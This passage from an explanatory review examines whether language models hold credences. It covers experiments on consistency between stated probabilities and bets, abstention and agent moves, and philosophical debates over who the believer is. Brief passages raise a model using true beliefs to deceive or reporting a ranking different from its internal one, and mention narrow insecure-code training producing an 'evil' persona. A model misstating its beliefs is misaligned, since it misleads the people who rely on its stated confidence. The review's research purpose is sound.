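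The evidence for a shared order is weaker for less capable models, because the predictions for them were noisy. The accuracy of the predictions is the only test of whether the order is real, since the formula is built so that a higher z makes action more likely in every version, and the fit therefore always produces a common order. Smolin and Wilder write that early language models may not be usefully described as having beliefs, so the shift in cutoffs can't explain all of those models' inconsistency.

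### Variation between runs of one model

Random choices of tokens can make the same model's written reasoning differ between runs. In one run, the model might focus on the smoker's age and estimate a 30% chance of a heart attack, while in another it might focus on his history of heartburn and estimate 15%.

To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. This gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same reasoning.

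In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers usually predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still predicted one another to some extent. Separate runs of a model therefore tend to have similar beliefs, but each run also forms beliefs of its own.

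This makes it more likely that variation between runs explains some of the failures of sufficiency. The probability a model states in one conversation partly reflects that conversation, and its decision in another can depend on a different belief. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for both after the same reasoning. The first reply might then influence the second, unless they branched the conversation before asking either question, as Smolin and Wilder did.

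Large changes of mind seem to be rare in frontier models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeats questions chosen so that ambiguity and indifference can't explain a contradiction, and finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves. Models that researchers had trained on a narrow task to give them an unusual trait often contradicted themselves, including on questions about themselves and about AI safety, so results from such models may not apply to ordinary ones. A model's probabilities can also vary without producing a contradiction. If it puts the chance of a heart attack at 15% one time and 30% another, both answers imply that a heart attack is less likely than not.

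### Bets that contradict stated confidence

Other studies find much larger gaps between what models report and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then gave it $100 and asked it to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecast.

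A model should bet on an event when its probability for the event, p, is greater than the market's, m, and against it when p is less than m. The best amount depends on the goal. To maximize the average logarithm of its wealth, a model with p greater than m should bet (p − m) / (1 − m) of its money on the event. With p at 55.4% and m at 45.4%, that is $18.30 of every $100.

No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero. Inability to do the calculation doesn't fully explain these results, because when the event was a fair coin landing heads, six of the seven models always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models chose exactly the right amounts.

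The betting prompt included the market's probability, but the questions about confidence didn't. A model might reasonably revise its probability after seeing what other forecasters think, but moving toward the market's figure wouldn't by itself reverse a bet. If a model at 70% sees that the market is at 40% and moves halfway toward it, its new probability of 55% is still above 40%, so it should still bet on the event. To reverse the bet, it would have to move past the market's figure. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a reversal when the two probabilities are close, such as 52% and 50%, but is a less convincing explanation when they are far apart.

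Pal and colleagues also tested whether models were more likely to look up an answer when they were less confident. They gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool to use if they were unsure. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and tested only whether searches became less common as confidence rose. Most models showed this pattern, but only moderately, and some combinations of model and confidence measure showed almost no relationship.

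In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its more confident answers more often. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

A model can also report informative confidence and still fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines models that could decline to answer when mistakes carried a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The models mostly kept answering even when penalties were high. They would have lost less by declining whenever their reported confidence fell below a simple cutoff.

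### An agent that walks into walls

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. The model moved around a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose one of four directions.

Instead of asking the model for its beliefs, the researchers trained separate programs to decode its position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal activations. They inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The belief–action gap is then

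highest expected value of any move − expected value of the chosen move

with both expected values calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose the decoded belief puts the key to the right with a probability of 80% and to the left with a probability of 20%, and moving toward the key is worth 1. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

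The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, and the share of positions decoded exactly fell from 35% to 13%. So reasoning didn't seem to narrow the gap by giving the model a more precise belief about where it was.

These figures depend on how well the researchers estimated the model's values. Their estimates correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the estimated values are wrong, a move can look inconsistent when it isn't. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the gap might have shrunk partly because the fit improved.

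More direct evidence comes from three steps where the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the grid in a separate query, the model correctly answered that the direction it chose was blocked. Three cases can't show how common such mistakes are, and the separate question may have led the model to notice a wall it had overlooked when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. That move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of the model's six answers about the grid was correct. The researchers then added a sentence asserting, without new evidence, that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%.

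### Why the studies disagree

Model capability explains part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder find that consistency broadly rises with capability, and their most capable models are newer than any in Pal and colleagues' study. But capability isn't enough to predict consistency, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than GPT-4o mini when users challenged its answers. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration.

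The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder gave models all the evidence at once and asked for a single decision. In other tests, the model saw a market price or a user's objection after reporting its belief and before acting, and the agent in the grid had to choose moves whose benefits came several steps later. A model could act consistently with its reported belief about one patient's kidney disease and still do badly in these situations.

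How a study measures belief matters too. Smolin and Wilder asked models to reason before stating a probability. Yamin and colleagues required replies that contained only the probabilities, which may have put Llama 4 Scout at a disadvantage because, unlike DeepSeek-R1, it doesn't reason before it replies. Pal and colleagues used stated numbers, token probabilities and the share of repeated answers that agreed. Repeated answers had the highest average consistency, at 0.61, compared with 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated numbers. But the study used repeated answers only for user challenges and stated numbers only for bets and searches, so these averages don't show which measure is best.

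Finally, the studies differ on what counts as acting on a belief. Suppose a model bets on an event only when its stated probability is at least 15 points above the market's, and otherwise bets against the event. If the model's probability is 50% and the market's is 40%, the model bets against the event. Pal and colleagues would count that bet as a contradiction, but Smolin and Wilder could still predict the model's choices accurately by fitting a higher cutoff for bets. With a fixed market price, the model could also pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its bets depend only on its stated probability and shift in the right direction as that probability rises.

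## Does a language model have a belief state to be represented?

If we call a model's ranking of the smoker's diagnoses faithful, we assume that the model has beliefs for the ranking to match. Realists hold that a credence is an internal state, which a model's outputs may reflect well or badly. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing that belief to it. Sceptics accept that talking about a model's confidence is useful, but doubt that current methods measure any such state.

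### Credence as an internal state

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such statements:

- The semantic claim is that researchers generally mean them literally.
- The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive.
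- The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not track them, so the statements may be mostly false.

Keeling and Street defend the semantic claim by ruling out two other readings of the statements. They argue that researchers attribute confidence in facts about films and medicine, not only in which word comes next, so the statements aren't just shorthand for next-token probabilities. Many of these researchers also want models to be honest and worry that a model could seem well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own, so the researchers can't all be treating the numbers as merely useful figures.

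The metaphysical claim that language models have degrees of confidence rests on an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated space using typed commands and then describe it. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street add that a separate program can use a model's internal activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But the program might be detecting desires that happen to be stronger for true statements. Even if it detects beliefs, they might not come in degrees.

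Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for deciding whether an internal representation is a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right about questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** It roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, covers combinations such as "A and B", and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
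- **Uniformity:** The same method of decoding it works across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** The model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

A representation can meet the first three requirements and fail the last. Suppose a model's activations contain a number for each of the smoker's possible diagnoses: 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. These numbers are close to the true frequencies and add up to 1, and the same decoding method works for questions about broken bones and capital cities. But the model produces its answers by a separate process, which completes "chest pain" with whatever diagnosis most often follows it in text. If a researcher swaps the number for reflux with the number for heart attack, the model's answers, stated percentages and choice of tests all stay the same, because the model doesn't act on those numbers.

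Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the opposite result with an imaginary model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation.

A model's outputs can rank outcomes differently from the beliefs it uses. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would be as useful to a model for deceiving people as for informing them. A model could represent reflux as the most likely diagnosis, rely on that representation, and still name a heart attack first as a precaution. For a realist, an output ranking is unfaithful when it differs from the model's beliefs in this way.

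The other requirements don't identify beliefs on their own either. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the true statements are nearly the same ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. A model's representation of either property can also be coherent. A number that seems to measure how likely a model considers each diagnosis might therefore measure how many doctors would agree with it.

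Another difficulty for realism is that a model may have no single belief on a question. Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, where they exist, come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If three heuristics put the chance of a heart attack at 21%, 22% and 23%, they nearly agree, and we might say that the model has a belief. If they put it at 5%, 20% and 41%, the model may have no belief about it, or the researcher may have found the wrong heuristics. A model that averaged its heuristics would output 22% in both cases.

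### Doubts about measurement

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim concerns three methods: asking a model for its confidence, counting how often it gives the same answer, and reading its token probabilities. A single stated number is a weak guide because the model picks its tokens partly at random and could have given a different number. Counting repeated answers reduces this problem, but the counts depend on the sampling temperature and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

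Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, because these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. They still see no positive reason to think that how often a model gives an answer shows its credence in that answer.

Some of these doubts matter less for an ordering. If a researcher compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", changing the temperature changes the share that goes to "yes" for each diagnosis but not the order of the diagnoses. Excluding unlikely tokens can change the order. If the rule keeps only the most likely token, diagnoses with "yes" shares of 60% and 83% both get "yes" every time and tie in the ranking.

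Token probabilities raise a further problem, because they belong to words while credences belong to propositions. We need a rule that connects the two, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose a doctor asks a model separately whether the smoker has reflux and whether he is having a heart attack, and the model's replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Reflux | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
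| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Other words of agreement | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "No" and its synonyms | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| "Probably", "perhaps" or "unsure" | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The simple principle counts only "yes" and ranks heart attack first, by 0.45 to 0.40. The additive principle also counts synonyms of "yes" and ranks reflux first, by 0.50 to 0.48. The normalised principle divides agreement by the total for agreement and disagreement, which gives 0.83 for reflux and 0.60 for heart attack. The choice of principle can therefore change the ranking.

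Keeling and Street reject all three principles. The simple principle leaves out other ways to say yes, and the additive one counts irrelevant words against the proposition. The normalised principle excludes "probably" and "unsure", although these also express attitudes to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". A model's probabilities can also change when someone rewords the question, so any principle tied to one wording is arbitrary.

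Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, nevertheless define a model's credence with a normalised formula. They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it is reflux" because these also include comments on the model's confidence. If such replies helped to determine the credence, we couldn't use it to check whether the comments were appropriate.

That is a good reason to distinguish the two, but it doesn't make the formula a good measure when most replies are hedged. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.001 and "unsure" 0.979, the formula gives a credence of about 95%. Hofweber and colleagues say that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and doesn't work for a model that can lie. By their definition, the order of a model's yes-or-no probabilities always matches its credences, so these probabilities can't misrepresent what it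 believes.

The main objection to scepticism is that separate methods often agree. Smolin and Wilder could explain most of the variation in capable models' answers with one hidden number (see the previous section). A sceptic who denies that any of the methods track anything like a credence could reply that something else, such as how often a disease appears near certain symptoms in text, affects all the answers in the same way. But that reply is less convincing when the answers also respond sensibly to changes in payoffs. Keeling and Street's criticisms apply to the three methods they discuss, not to this kind of evidence from choices.

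### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so they don't need to find an internal credence. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) examine language models from this view, according to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view, and wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

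The best argument for interpretationism is that we attribute beliefs to one another based on behavior, and did so successfully for thousands of years before anyone could examine a brain. If a ranking of diagnoses predicts what a model will say, which tests it will order and which bets it will accept, that is enough for an interpretationist to call the ranking the model's belief ordering.

The main objection is that the view gives beliefs to too many things. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Congdon (2025) gives the example of ELIZA in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. ELIZA was a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions. We could say that it had something like a desire to know more about the user, but Congdon feels that ELIZA differs from a language model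 in kind, not just in degree.

Wilder accepts that a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behavior by treating it as a roughly rational agent that believes what it should, given its information and purposes. Being predictable in some other way isn't enough. This standard excludes many simple systems, such as the chatbot ELIZA. If a smoker's troponin result came back high, we would expect a system with beliefs to rank heart attack higher and choose different tests, but ELIZA would only ask another question.

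The same standard can help when different beliefs and values predict the same choices. Agent 2, described earlier, considered reflux and a heart attack equally likely but bet as if reflux were likelier, because it valued winnings more if the smoker had reflux. If the agent's evidence was that half of such patients have each condition, Wilder's standard favours the interpretation that the agent had equal credences and unusual values. But this assumes that the agent responded correctly to its evidence, and researchers sometimes want to find out whether it did.

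Realists and interpretationists can therefore disagree about the same model. Suppose a model represents reflux as the most likely diagnosis but always names a heart attack first. An interpretationist can say either that it believes a heart attack is most likely or that it strongly prefers caution. Penalizing false alarms more heavily might distinguish the two, because a cautious model that considered reflux more likely should eventually start naming reflux first. If no possible change in the model's situation would distinguish them, an interpretationist can say there is nothing more to know, while a realist would look at the internal representation.

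The philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". The Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes how he treats language models as quasi-agents that have both. This lets us discuss how a model's quasi-beliefs rank the diagnoses without deciding whether they are real beliefs, though Congdon objects that we must eventually decide.

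Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more radical sceptical argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "22%" hasn't reported a credence. The output could still be useful evidence, just as an animal's tracks are evidence about the animal without being statements.

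### Do the norms of coherence apply?

The tests in earlier sections checked whether models' answers obey the rules of probability. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether models ought to obey them at all. An irrational system, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, fails to meet standards that apply to it. An arational system, such as a toaster, isn't subject to those standards.

Hofweber and colleagues count a state as a belief only if it is supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it. Pretraining selects a model's internal states for predicting text, so those states need to predict well but need not be true. A pretrained model could also assign probabilities above 50% to both a statement and its negation because each is common in the training text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude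 that pretrained models are generally arational.

Later training can change this, because a model's internal states can acquire the function of being true if developers reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states can then be beliefs, and that both logic and the rules of probability apply to them. Their argument rests partly on the result described earlier, that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting a model to the world through a camera, might have the same effect as rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe is true, and that these beliefs are sometimes wrong.

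Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people form true beliefs because true beliefs are useful. A model could likewise track the truth in order to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth isn't the same as having truth as a standard of correctness, but they would then have to explain how human beliefs got that standard.

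Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models can be well calibrated over meanings, while later training often makes models overconfident. Hofweber and colleagues' argument therefore has the surprising implication that a well-calibrated pretrained model has no beliefs, while a later, overconfident version might. This is consistent, because a state can have a function and perform it badly. But for someone who wants to know which diagnosis is more likely, how well the state performs its function matters more than what that function is.

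Even when the norms apply, a violation can be hard to interpret. If a model trained for truthfulness gives incoherent answers, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have accurately learned text that contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control.

They also argue that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for one. That seems too strict for a model that reads the smoker's test results in a prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on information it reads during a conversation, but they leave open which rules these updates should follow.

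### Is belief only an order?

A model might have a real belief state that ranks events by likelihood but contains no exact probabilities. An observer who assigned probabilities would then be adding the numbers. The numbers on the Mohs scale of hardness are similar. They rank minerals from talc at 1 to diamond at 10 by which can scratch which, but diamond isn't ten times as hard as talc.

The argument for this view is that many numerical scales reproduce the same comparisons. An earlier example used the probabilities (0.49, 0.26, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), which rank all eight events in the same order. Squaring the probability of every event also preserves the order, although the resulting numbers no longer add up as probabilities do. If a model's state contains only the comparisons, nothing about the model makes one of these scales correct.

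But betting and weighing risks depend on ratios, as Elliott argues. Suppose a bet on the second diagnosis gains 2.5 points if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. An agent that cares only about its average score should accept when the probability of that diagnosis is above 1/3.5, or about 29%. It should decline under the first set of probabilities, which gives the diagnosis a 26% chance, and accept under the second, which gives it 33%. Two agents with the same ranking of the eight events can therefore make different choices, so the ranking can't be all that guides them.

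Someone who thinks belief is ordinal could explain the difference in two ways. The agents could have different values, since we can infer only the combination of beliefs and values from a choice. Or their orderings could also compare diagnoses with events of known probability, such as the lottery described earlier, and differ in those comparisons. It remains unclear whether a model makes these finer comparisons consistently or only has a rough order of diagnoses.

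A language model's activations are numbers, but the model might use only their order. Herrmann and Levinstein's test for use suggests an experiment. If a researcher found a representation of the smoker's diagnoses, they could raise the number for heart attack from 0.22 to 0.38 and lower the number for reflux from 0.61 to 0.45, which would leave reflux first and heart attack second. If the model then accepted bets on a heart attack that it had declined before, the sizes of the numbers would be affecting what it does. If its bets changed only when the two diagnoses swapped places, their order would be enough to explain those bets.

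### Whose belief is it?

A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, so we also need to know which entity has the belief. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates. The trained network is one, but its weights don't change during a conversation and its behaviour varies greatly between contexts. The hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can process several conversations at once.

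Another candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through.

Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the model's unchanging weights last through a conversation, and that these are too little to make a single believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward information it computed while reading earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They think this supports the virtual instance over the thread, because the links exist only within one model.

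The believer could also be a persona, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" persona that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin take such results as evidence that personas can be coherent and repeatable. They consider two versions of the view that the believer is a persona plausible, one that ties the persona to a single conversation and one that ties it to the model.

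Whether a ranking counts as stable depends on what we take the believer to be. Suppose a model always ranks heart attack first when it plays an anxious emergency doctor and reflux first when it plays a statistician. The ranking is unstable if the trained network is the believer, but if each persona is a believer, there are two stable rankings, and averaging them would be like averaging two doctors' opinions. Wilder also raises the possibility that an agent with its own beliefs exists beneath the personas, in which case that agent might believe neither ranking.

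Some experiments, such as those by Yamin and colleagues, collect a model's probabilities and actions in separate conversations. If each conversation has its own believer, a mismatch between the probabilities and the actions may be a disagreement between believers rather than a failure to act on a belief.

A researcher could make any ranking look stable by treating every reply as coming from a separate believer. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by looking for entities whose behaviour we can predict with coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. A researcher who tests the smoker's diagnoses across many conversations should therefore decide which entity the ranking belongs to before looking at how much the answers vary.
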